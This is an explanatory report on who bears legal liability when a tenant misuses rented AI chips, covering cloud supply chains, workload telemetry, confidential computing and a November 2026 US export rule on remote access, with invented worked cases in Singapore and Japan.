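# Who bears liability when one tenant misuses shared AI infrastructure

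## The supply chain for shared AI computing, and who can see or stop misuse

Artificial intelligence runs on specialized chips, which are housed in large numbers in data centers that supply power, cooling and network links. Many companies that train or use AI models rent computing power from a cloud provider, often through a reseller that has rented it first. A customer that shares equipment with others is called a tenant. When a tenant uses that equipment to break the law, regulators and victims can pursue both the tenant and the companies that supplied the equipment. Lawyers call the suppliers' responsibility intermediary liability. A supplier's share of it usually depends on what the supplier knew about the tenant and what it could have done to stop the misuse.

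In a hypothetical case, a small software company in Singapore rents 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for sixty days and tells the seller it wants to train a customer-service chatbot. Its undisclosed owner is a military supplier headquartered in China. The owner's engineers log in and train a model that finds and exploits flaws in other people's software. Months later, somebody uses the model to attack a group of hospitals, which have to cancel operations for a week.

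The chipmaker sold the chips to a server maker, which built them into machines with eight chips each. A cloud provider bought 128 of these machines and installed them in a hall in Norway that it leases from a data center owner. A reseller rented the machines from the cloud provider and sold the Singapore company, the tenant, access to them. The Chinese parent is the end user, because it decides what the chips compute. In practice, one company may hold several of these positions. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centers, rents out computing power and trains its own models. The positions can also be divided further. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, noted in January 2025 guidance that different parties may own a data center, guard it, own the chips, run the computer security and use the computing.

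The rental exceeds a licensing threshold in US export law, which rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), their speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 1,024 of them have a TPP of about 16 million. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million in the remote-access rule that BIS (2026) announced in November. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than that to companies with a Chinese parent, but nobody in the invented case applied for one.

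### What a tenant rents

Tenants can share equipment more or less closely. For small jobs, a provider uses software to split one server into virtual machines for different customers. Each virtual machine has its own operating system and keeps its code and data isolated. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud providers could do for AI regulation, notes that large AI jobs tend to run on servers dedicated to a single tenant. That tenant still shares the building, power supply and network with others. Recent Nvidia systems also allow an intermediate arrangement. On the B300, the host can split the chips into groups of one, two, four or eight for separate tenants, while the links between chips stay shared (*The Serialized Bridge*, 2026).

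The provider's control depends largely on the product. A tenant who rents a bare machine installs all the software on it, including the operating system. The provider keeps only the network and the power to take the machine back, so it can only leave the tenant alone or shut the tenant out. On a managed platform, the provider runs the underlying software and assigns jobs to chips, so it can measure each job separately. The customer of a finished model sends prompts to a model that the provider runs, and the provider can ordinarily read prompts, filter them and refuse individual ones.

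The invented tenant rents bare machines. The companies around it stand roughly as follows.

| Party | What it can learn | What stays hidden from it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Its direct buyers, their orders and stated destinations | Who rents the chips later | Refuse a sale, withhold support |
| Server maker | The buyer and the delivery address | Use after delivery | Refuse a sale or a repair |
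| Data center owner | Ownership papers, visitors, power use | Remote users, code, data | Audit, end the lease, cut power |
| Cloud provider | Account holder, payment, chip-hours, network traffic, load on the chips | Code and data; a reseller's customers | Suspend the account, switch off machines |
| Reseller | The tenant's name, payment and stated purpose | An owner the tenant conceals; the content of the work | Refuse the tenant, end its access |
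| Tenant | Who logs in under its account | Possibly what its parent does with the results | Stop the job |
| End user | The whole project | Little | Not start it |

### Papers, payments and chip-hours

A chipmaker knows little about who uses its chips after it sells them, and regulators have written rules with that in mind. A US export rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 sets conditions for selling certain chips to China. One condition is that the company that ultimately receives the chips must run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized remote use. KYC means establishing who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Once the chips are abroad, the seller depends on its buyer's checks.

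A data center owner may own only the building, but it may now have to consider export controls, which many such owners could until recently assume did not concern them. Greenberg Traurig's advisory *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* warns of this change because US controls follow a chip for its whole life, wherever it goes. The law firm advises owners to ask who owns the chips in their building, under what export license the chips came and who uses them. It also suggests that leases include a promise to obey US law, a right to audit and a right to terminate. In the invented case, the owner would find the paperwork in order, because the cloud provider bought the machines lawfully and the fraud happened two contracts further down.

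Cloud providers know far more about their customers. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Providers collect names, billing addresses, card details and the IP addresses from which customers log in, though a customer can fake much of this. They also record which machines a customer has and for how many hours, which is hard or impossible to falsify because the bill depends on it. Power draw and traffic between servers, which providers monitor to keep their equipment healthy, are the most useful data for judging what a tenant is doing. Some providers also log how busy each chip is. Providers do not ordinarily inspect customers' code or data, and their terms of service forbid it except for maintenance, with permission or when the law requires it.

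Chip-hours alone put a ceiling on what a tenant can have computed. Heim and colleagues call the method compute accounting: multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the time and the share of peak speed that real work achieves. With their assumed share of 34 percent, the invented rental gives

1,024 × (9.89 × 10^14 operations per second) × (5.18 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.34 ≈ 1.8 × 10^24 operations.

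This is less than a fiftieth of the 10^26 operations at which a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report a training run. A provider that looked only for very large runs would miss this one.

A provider might not even see the whole training run, because a tenant can train for a month with one provider, then move the partly trained model to another. Each provider then has records of only its part of the run. Heim and colleagues argue that this is impractical near the frontier, because a threshold set just above today's models would force an evader to split the training of a next-generation model across more than ten providers. Their argument is strong for the largest models but doesn't apply to a run on 1,024 chips.

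The reseller creates a wider gap. Unless the contract requires the reseller to pass on its customers' details, the cloud provider's customer file names only the reseller, not the Singapore company. The reseller has its own file on the Singapore company, but an accurate name and a valid card don't reveal a concealed parent. Banks use "enhanced due diligence" for risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the real owner. Heim and colleagues think providers may need to do the same for a determined adversary. But they have in mind a handful of very large customers, and such checks would be expensive for a reseller with hundreds of mid-sized ones.

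### Telling training from other work

If the law forbids a tenant to train models but allows it to run finished ones (inference), the provider can often tell which the tenant is doing without reading its code. In a large training run, the chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training and inference need comparable amounts of power overall, so the evidence is in how power use changes over time.

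In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine standard readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second from nine models of Nvidia chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then disguised training in twenty ways and tested each disguise on a version of the software that had not been trained on it. Detection stayed at 90 percent or better for fifteen of the disguises, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent in the hardest cases.

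Even results this good are awkward for a provider, because the software wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the work that was not training. A provider with 10,000 honest inference jobs and ten hidden training runs would get about 300 false alarms and at most ten true ones, and each false alarm would put a lawful customer under suspicion. Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect providers to make the alarm less sensitive, even though it would then miss more hidden training runs.

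Readings of what a chip is doing are harder to trust when the party being monitored controls the system that reports them. A tenant on a virtual machine cannot reach the provider's own software, but a tenant on a bare machine runs the operating system through which the chip reports, and a data center operator monitored by a regulator controls everything. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) starts from the observation that current chips offer few readings an outsider can trust. To get a signal that software cannot alter, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Hiding a workload is still possible, but the disguises they tried cut training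 speed by 28 to 69 percent.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of an H200 doing the work its operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different instead of trying to recognize training itself. The method caught at least 99.9 percent of the training samples, including disguised ones, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It depends entirely on the first recording. If an operator secretly trains while the inspector records, the monitor can miss later training and give no sign of a fault. Kimpson tested one chip running one small model, and Gargiulo and Kulp also tested a single chip, so neither result has yet been shown to hold in a data hall with thousands of chips.

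A meter at the building's power input would be cheaper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that it could catch at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. But they used simulated data in which one job accounted for nine-tenths of the peak AI load, which is very different from a building full of mid-sized tenants. Other equipment with a similar rhythm of power use also triggers the detector, and even a correct alarm would not show which tenant was responsible.

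Detection of this kind would not have helped the hospitals, because the Singapore company said it was training a model, and it was. Most training is lawful. This training was unlawful because of the identity of the owner and the purpose of the model, and neither can be detected from power use. This kind of detection suits rules about the type or amount of computing, since it can catch a tenant who lies about either. For everything else, the provider needs the customer file or the content of the work.

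### Encryption that shuts the provider out

The content of tenants' work is becoming harder for operators to see. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt data before working on it, and whoever runs the machine can then, in principle, read the prompts and the model. Confidential computing prevents this. The hardware sets aside a protected area, the trusted execution environment, and proves to the tenant that the area is genuine before the tenant sends anything in. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list the system's owners and operators among those who cannot access the user's data under confidential computing. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the operator can run a job without being able to read or alter it.

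*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that an early version, on Nvidia's H100, left the chip's main memory and the direct links between chips unencrypted, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises this protection for whole racks of its Rubin chips at close to normal speed. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want it, but it also protects tenants with something to hide. A provider that sells it can truthfully tell a court that it had no means of reading the tenant's work.

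Under confidential computing, the provider keeps some control. *The Serialized Bridge* notes that the host still starts the virtual machines, assigns chips to them and runs the network between chips. The host can count chip-hours and shut down a job it cannot read. Confidential computing could also help oversight, since a tenant might use it to prove one fact about its work, such as which data it trained on, while keeping the rest secret. Heim and colleagues saw promise in this in 2024, but nobody had fully tested it in commercial service at that time. It also requires a tenant who is willing to provide the proof.

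### Kinds of legal exposure

The hospitals would sue for damages, money that a court orders one party to pay another for harm. A government can impose a civil fine without a criminal trial, prosecute, or take away a license or privilege that a business depends on. Under US export and sanctions law, a civil fine can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Greenberg Traurig. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and, for individuals, twenty years in prison. The government may also bar an offender from receiving US exports, which could be worse than any fine for a cloud provider that depends on American chips.

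Whether a company is liable depends on the standard of fault. Under strict liability, the cloud provider is liable for a violation even if it took every care and knew nothing. Under negligence, it is liable only if it failed to take the care a reasonable company would take, so the hospitals would have to show, among other things, that a reasonable provider would have asked its reseller who the customers were. Under a knowledge standard, the provider is liable only if it was aware of the facts. An intent standard is narrower still. For the most serious crimes, a prosecutor must show that the company set out to do what the law forbids or knew it was acting unlawfully.

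Requiring knowledge for liability causes the most trouble in practice, because it can reward a company for not checking for misuse. US export rules try to prevent this by treating awareness that a fact is highly probable as knowledge, and by allowing officials to infer that awareness from a company's willful avoidance of the facts. A provider that ignored a dozen logins from a Chinese military supplier could not plead ignorance, but one that had never received the login records would have a better defense.

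Export control law also mixes standards of liability. Greenberg Traurig describes most export controls as strict liability rules, under which knowledge raises the penalty. But the November 2026 rule requires a license only when the exporter has the relevant knowledge, and a foreign company that buys chips knowing they left the United States unlawfully commits a separate violation. The chipmaker, the data center owner and the reseller could therefore face three different tests over the same 1,024 chips.

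### Seeing, stopping and paying

Of all the suppliers, the reseller had the best chance of detecting the Singapore company's deception, because only the reseller dealt with the company directly, took its money and heard its story about the chatbot. But the reseller earns a thin margin on machines it does not own, and thoroughly investigating the customer's ownership might cost more than the sale brought in.

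The cloud provider could have stopped the training within minutes by switching off 128 machines, but its records showed a reseller that paid on time. Suspending the reseller's whole account on suspicion would have cut off all its other customers too. The data center owner's control is even less precise, since cutting power to the hall stops every tenant in it.

Neither the reseller nor the tenant could compensate the hospitals for a week of canceled operations. The parent company might be able to, but it is in a country whose courts are unlikely to enforce an American or Norwegian judgment against a military supplier. That leaves the cloud provider and, above all, the chipmaker, which has the most money in the chain and knew the least about the tenant. Economists often recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but here several companies each hold only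 part of the ability to prevent it. Contracts can pass the cost back down the chain, and Greenberg Traurig advises data center owners to demand that tenants indemnify them, or promise to cover their losses. Such a promise is worth little when the tenant is a shell company with no money.

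## Cloud providers: the US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

For most of the history of cloud computing, the US Commerce Department treated the rental of computing power as a service not covered by export law. Its export bureau, BIS, took that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing. Export controls apply to goods, software and technical knowledge, and a provider sends none of these to a customer who only runs calculations on its machines. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014 and reasoned similarly about hosted software. A foreign customer could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as the customer could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

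In October 2022, the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent the same ones in a third country and train the same model on them. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the November 2026 rule as closing that loophole.

BIS had already narrowed the gap by restricting who could buy chips. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026), from November 17, 2023, exporters needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company operated elsewhere. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider with a data center abroad. Such a provider could no longer install restricted chips in Malaysia, for instance,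 unless someone obtained a license. However, a Malaysian provider could still install the chips there and rent all of them to the Chinese provider.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for chips worldwide and for the weights (learned numbers) of some AI models. Under that rule, a cloud provider's risk came mainly from the finished model. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that a provider could aid and abet a violation, and advised providers facing that risk to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS warned the same month that older controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence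 could require a license if a provider knew a customer was training a model for those purposes. Ordinary commercial rentals stayed outside the controls.

The announcement left some companies unsure whether the 2023 headquarters test had also been dropped. BIS said in guidance dated May 31, 2026 that it had not. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether a gap had ever existed.

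Under the same guidance, "bona fide", or good-faith, data center operators who otherwise followed export law did not have to stop using chips they already had. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* lists the protected activities as ongoing use, storage, disposal and servicing. These closely match the activities covered by a general prohibition in US export law, which forbids anyone to use, store, dispose of or service an item they know was exported unlawfully. Without this protection, an operator who discovered that its supplier had failed to get a required license might have had to switch off the machines, and every lawful tenant on them would have lost service because of the supplier's violation.

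### Attaching the license to the chip

BIS announced the new rule on November 15, 2026, and it took effect four days later as section 744.24 of the export regulations. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the public is still commenting on it. BIS attached the license requirement to the chip and treated remote access as one of the chip's uses, rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Anyone who exports a covered chip, ships it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that gives Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. Wiley Rein concludes that BIS has materially narrowed its old position without entirely overturning it.

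This control covers advanced AI chips, the servers built around them, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that it does not cover high-bandwidth memory, a component such chips depend on. Many US export rules exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up less than a set share of its value, often 25 percent. The firm notes that this exemption does not apply here, so a server maker that knows of the prohibited use cannot rely on it.

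The rule covers data centers anywhere abroad, including one in Norway or Japan with a Chinese tenant. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centers "wherever located" and bases coverage on where the customer is headquartered, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the rule as covering data centers in countries under US arms embargoes. The rule probably does not cover a data center in Virginia, even with the same Chinese tenant, because chips that stay in the United States are never exported, and US law defines an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country.

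The rule covers any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The list has more than twenty members, including Iran and North Korea, but only China, which includes Hong Kong under US export law, has a large AI industry. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company is clearly covered. It is less clear whether the rule covers a Singapore company owned personally by a Chinese businessman, because he is not a parent company, or a start-up that moves its registered office out of China but leaves its managers there.

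### The threshold in chips

The license requirement applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. That many chips fit in 95 eight-chip servers, a small installation for a company that trains the largest models.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long the customer keeps the chips. A tenant with 800 H100s for a week is above it. A tenant with 750 for a year is below it and can do nearly fifty times as much computing. On the assumptions used earlier for the Singapore company's rental, 750 H100s running for a year would perform about

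750 × (9.89 × 10^14 operations per second) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) × 0.34 ≈ 8 × 10^24 operations,

more than four times the size of that training run. BIS presumably chose a limit on speed because it's easier to apply when a license decision has to come before the chips ship or the rental starts. Nobody can know then exactly how many hours a tenant will use. The limit slows a patient developer down without stopping it.

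An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a cluster among its own buildings, because the limit also applies across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two data centers in Tokyo and Osaka that pass jobs back and forth would count as one. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from one provider and 700 from an unrelated one, for a total of more than 22 million TPP, without either provider exceeding the limit at its own site. Inference or a batch of separate experiments is easy to split this way, but a single training run is difficult to split because the chips need to exchange results constantly.

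BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary commerce, but to apply it, the operator has to know what its tenant is computing. ByteDance, for example, developed TikTok's recommendation system and also trains language models, and it can use the same kind of chip for both. Monitoring power use to distinguish training from inference would not identify exempt work, because recommender systems also have to be trained. An operator that rents out bare machines would largely have to rely on what the tenant says, or ask for proof, which confidential computing might one day supply.

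### Who applies for the license

A license application can come from someone other than the cloud provider. Who is responsible depends on when the Chinese customer becomes involved.

| What happens | Who needs the license |
|---|---|
| A US seller ships chips to a foreign data center, knowing that Chinese companies will use more than the threshold there | The seller, as exporter |
| A server maker in Taiwan ships finished machines to Japan with the same knowledge | The server maker, as reexporter |
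| A foreign data center already has the chips and begins to serve such customers | The owner, the operator or "other party making the transfer" |
| A data center served such customers before the rule and wants to continue | The data center, by February 17, 2027 |
| Anyone sends covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The sender, whoever the tenant is, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or US parent and the sender files reports |

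The licensing system affects cloud providers most directly when a data center already has the chips. US export law defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so an operator can make one without moving the chips, by signing up a new tenant. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the company that now has the chips had no part in the original sale.

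BIS named the owner, the operator and any other party making the transfer without ranking them. Where one company owns the chips and another runs the data center, their contract will have to settle which of them applies for a license. A reseller could also be the "other party", since it decides who gets the machines it has rented. If each assumes that someone else has a license, the government can choose which of them to pursue. BIS will decide applications case by case, so a license is possible but not assured.

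A data center that was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule has 90 days to seek a license. If it continues after that without one, it will, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests losing access to American chips more than a fine. That is a serious threat to a provider that plans to replace its chips every few years, and it works even in countries where American officials have no power to inspect a building or collect money.

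### What a provider is taken to know

Almost everything in the rule depends on "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness that a fact is highly probable. The regulations treat "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of knowledge, and they cover future events as well as existing facts. Officials may infer awareness from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts, but carelessness alone does not amount to knowledge. A provider that reads a suspicious document and files it away is therefore in a worse position than one that carelessly fails to notice it, though a provider may have trouble proving which of the two it did.

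BIS has long advised exporters to look for "red flags", circumstances suggesting that a sale is not what the customer claims. An exporter that finds one must ask questions and get satisfactory answers before going ahead. It must not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to stop customers from volunteering awkward information. If there are no red flags, it can generally accept what the customer says and need not investigate unless the regulations expressly require it.

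In its summary of the November rule, BIS wrote that data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters "are required to perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on whether those customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed countries. An operator that takes this requirement seriously will ask every large customer for ownership records, trace its shareholders up to the ultimate parent, check where that parent has its headquarters, and repeat the work when the customer changes hands. It will also want to know who will use the machines and for what.

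It is less clear what happens to an operator that skips the checks. If the checks are a separate duty, skipping them is a violation even if no tenant turns out to be Chinese. If they are only a way to avoid being found to have "knowledge", skipping them has no legal consequence until a Chinese tenant appears. Prosecutors will then use the omission as evidence that the operator didn't want to find out. The second interpretation fits better with a license requirement that is triggered by knowledge. It also gives a careless operator some protection, because an operator that never saw a red flag can argue that it didn't ignore one.

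### A worked example in Japan

Suppose a Japanese company runs one data center with several thousand H100 chips, which it bought lawfully in 2024. In December 2026 it rents 500 of them to a Chinese company and 300 to a reseller. The reseller's only customer for those chips is a Vietnamese firm whose parent company is in Shenzhen. Neither tenant runs a recommender system.

The direct customer has 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP, and the reseller's customer has 300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600. Together they have 12,665,600, which puts them 43 chips over the limit. The operator therefore needs a license if the limit applies to all Chinese-owned customers at the site combined, but not if it applies to each customer separately.

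BIS's explanation of the rule leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. It describes the new section as covering computing power supplied to "an entity" with a headquarters or parent in the listed places, which suggests a separate limit for each. Elsewhere it refers to data centers that supply significant volumes to "companies" there, which suggests a combined total. The word "aggregate" before TPP doesn't settle the question, because it could mean adding up chips, buildings or customers. Wiley Rein's summary uses the singular and Morrison Foerster's the plural. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest, and lists how aggregation works as a topic for public comments. Its advice allows for an even stricter count, in which a Chinese customer on a shared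 platform would have "access" to every chip in the pool.

Each of the simpler readings has sensible arguments for it. With a separate limit for each customer, a developer could get around the limit by renting through several subsidiaries, although BIS could prevent this by treating companies with the same ultimate parent as one customer. In the example, that would matter if the firm in Shenzhen were also the direct customer's parent. A combined limit prevents this evasion even when the common ownership is hidden, but it makes one tenant's contract depend on who else rents chips in the same building. The Chinese company with 500 chips did nothing to cause the excess and has no way to learn of it. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator will add the customers together and take back 43 chips from one or more of them.

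On the combined count, the operator's liability depends on what it knew about the reseller's customer. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so the Vietnamese firm still counts toward the total even though it goes through a reseller. But because of the reseller, the operator may not know about the firm. If the operator asked the reseller who would use the machines, received plausible ownership papers for a Vietnamese family business and saw nothing that contradicted them, it probably lacked the knowledge that would have required it to get a license. If the reseller forged the papers, it did have that knowledge and might be the party that made an unlawful transfer.

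Now suppose the operator never asked, and its network logs showed administrators connecting from Shenzhen every working day while a Shenzhen company paid the reseller's bills. A prosecutor could argue that the operator was aware of a high probability and disregarded it. The argument would be stronger if a sales manager had written that it was better not to know who the reseller's customer was. The case is harder if the operator asked nothing and received nothing suspicious because its contract with the reseller gave it no right to customer names. Under the older guidance, it could cite the absence of red flags in its defense. Under the due diligence sentence in the new rule, agreeing to a contract that hides the end user may itself look like willful avoidance, especially for a 300-chip rental.

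If the operator learns about the parent in Shenzhen only in the fourth month, the original transfer may still have been lawful, because the test is what a party knew at the time of the transaction. The operator would then need a license to renew the contract or add machines. If the reseller's transfer was unlawful, the general prohibition on servicing an item with knowledge of a violation could also apply to the operator from the day it found out. The safest course is to suspend access to the 300 chips and ask BIS, though this would hurt the Vietnamese firm if the operator has misread the records.

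### The price of a violation

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind these rules, the maximum civil fine per violation is $374,474, which Commerce adjusted for inflation in January 2025, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For rentals of this size, the second amount is greater. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 800 H100s bring in about $14 million a year, so the maximum would be about $28 million. If officials used the value of the chips instead of the rent, the maximum would be $40 million at an assumed $25,000 a chip. BIS usually reduces a penalty for a company that reports itself or had a real compliance program.

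The criminal penalties, up to $1 million and twenty years in prison, require willfulness, which broadly means that the defendant knew its conduct was unlawful. The Japanese operator's liability therefore depends on what it knew. It owes nothing if it didn't know who owned its customer, it faces a civil penalty if it knew but had no license, and its managers risk prison if they also understood that they were breaking the law. BIS can also bar a violator from American exports, or put a foreign company on the Entity List, so that suppliers need a license to sell to it.

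### Rentals from before the rule

In the rule, BIS also took positions on the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster calls these positions "significant but contestable". They matter because Commerce generally has five years to bring a civil case under the 2018 act, a period that covers every sale since the headquarters test began in 2023.

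The government's best argument probably rests on the word "for" in the 2023 test, which covers chips "for" an entity headquartered in China. If an operator in Malaysia ordered a cluster because a Chinese customer had already agreed to rent all of it, one can say in ordinary English that the chips were for the Chinese customer. BIS described the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", and in a case like this it seems to go only slightly beyond them.

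Cloud providers can answer that BIS told them in 2009 and again in 2014 that remote access did not need a license, and that the example in the 2023 regulation was a Chinese company that owned or ran the data center, not one that rented space in somebody else's. Wiley Rein writes flatly that, before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a license. The 90-day period for existing services to obtain a license also helps the providers, because BIS would have had little reason to grant it if those services had needed a license all along. An American court would be reluctant to punish a company for relying on the regulator's published opinion, but much less so if the company had set up the operator as a front to buy chips for the tenant. The real dispute is over deals that fall between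 ordinary rental and a front, such as a ten-year lease of a whole building to one Chinese tenant that also chose the equipment.

### Objections to the rule

Companies had no chance to comment before the rule bound them. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the 2018 act to skip the usual notice. The act allows this, since it exempts export controls from most of the ordinary procedure for making federal rules. It also exempts them from the usual form of court review, so a provider that thinks BIS has set the threshold badly has few ways to object other than filing a comment, which it can do until January 19, 2027. The way the government wrote the rule also drew criticism. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow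 of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This unusual authorship may help explain why the central term "aggregate" is so open to argument, though it doesn't make the rule unlawful.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the government gave no country-by-country evidence for singling out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and asks whether better enforcement of the old controls would have achieved as much. Commerce says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. The government has a recent reason to worry about Singapore, where officials suspect the data center company Megaspeed of passing chips or access to Chinese customers, but one company is weak evidence for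 singling out five countries. This part of the rule may burden lawful tenants more than the other part does. A Brazilian hospital network that wants to rent chips in São Paulo may have to wait for its provider's supplier to get a license, although nobody suspects the hospital or the provider of wrongdoing. A provider with an American parent can avoid the license by filing reports, which gives it an advantage over local competitors.

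The chip research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to a news summary of its work (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). That is a large sum for less than three weeks, but it does not separate losses the government intended, such as a canceled contract with a Chinese developer, from side effects, such as a delayed contract with a Thai bank. The firm also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If so, a rule on remote access addresses only part of the problem, because a Chinese company with smuggled chips at home has less need to rent them abroad.

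The same firm expects Chinese developers to adapt by training models in China and running the finished models overseas. The threshold is poorly suited to preventing this, since inference is easy to spread over several unrelated providers in amounts below 12 million TPP. Training in China would still put the developers at some disadvantage, and supporters of the rule can fairly argue that it achieves most of its purpose if it forces a rival to train on fewer or worse chips. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures two days before the rule took effect. Such measures could leave a provider with customers in both countries facing conflicting orders.

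Over-compliance, where providers refuse lawful customers to avoid a risk of liability, is the effect of the rule that the government can least easily measure. The rule allows a provider to rent 200 H100s to a Chinese university spin-off if the total at the site stays below the threshold. But the provider would have to trace ownership, count chips across linked sites and watch for changes of use, all for a modest contract. Many will find it cheaper to turn away anyone with a Chinese parent, and perhaps any reseller that won't name its customers. A higher threshold or a clear statement that customers count separately would reduce over-compliance but make evasion easier. BIS could also promise that a provider which completes specified checks will not be liable if a tenant deceives it. Providers would then have more reason to do the checks properly rather than avoid these customers.

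### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS still lacks a clear power over remote access itself because it tied its control to the movement or transfer of chips. The House of Representatives passed a bill to provide that power, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, ten months before BIS acted. The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. It would amend the 2018 act to let Commerce control a foreign person's access to a restricted item over a network, including through a cloud service, as it controls exports. The bill would not ban any rental by itself, and Commerce would still have to write rules saying which customers, chips and uses need a license.

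Both sides in the dispute about past rentals can cite the bill's passage. Cloud providers can argue that the House would not have voted for a new power if Commerce already had it. The government can reply that legislators often confirm an existing power to prevent lawsuits over it, and that the November rule regulates chips, which the 2018 act plainly covers. A statute would be most useful where the chip argument fails, such as when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia. That rental involves no export or foreign transfer, and Commerce could regulate it far more easily if the law let it control remote access itself.

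People who broadly support the bill disagree about how far "remote access" should extend beyond renting machines. If the law covered only bare-metal or virtual machines, a Chinese developer could move its training to a managed platform, where the provider runs the software, and produce much the same model. That is a strong reason to cover platforms where customers can train their own large models.

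One argument against a broad definition of access is that nearly every online service runs on somebody's chips. A law that treated each use of a remote chip as access could cover a Chinese exporter translating invoices or an airline running its booking software, and the provider would have to check customers who pose no danger. Providers of managed platforms also see more of the work and can stop a single job, so the government has less need to make them refuse the customer entirely. Counting chips also works badly on these platforms, because a provider may answer thousands of customers' requests on one group of chips within the same second, so no particular set of 758 chips belongs to any one customer.

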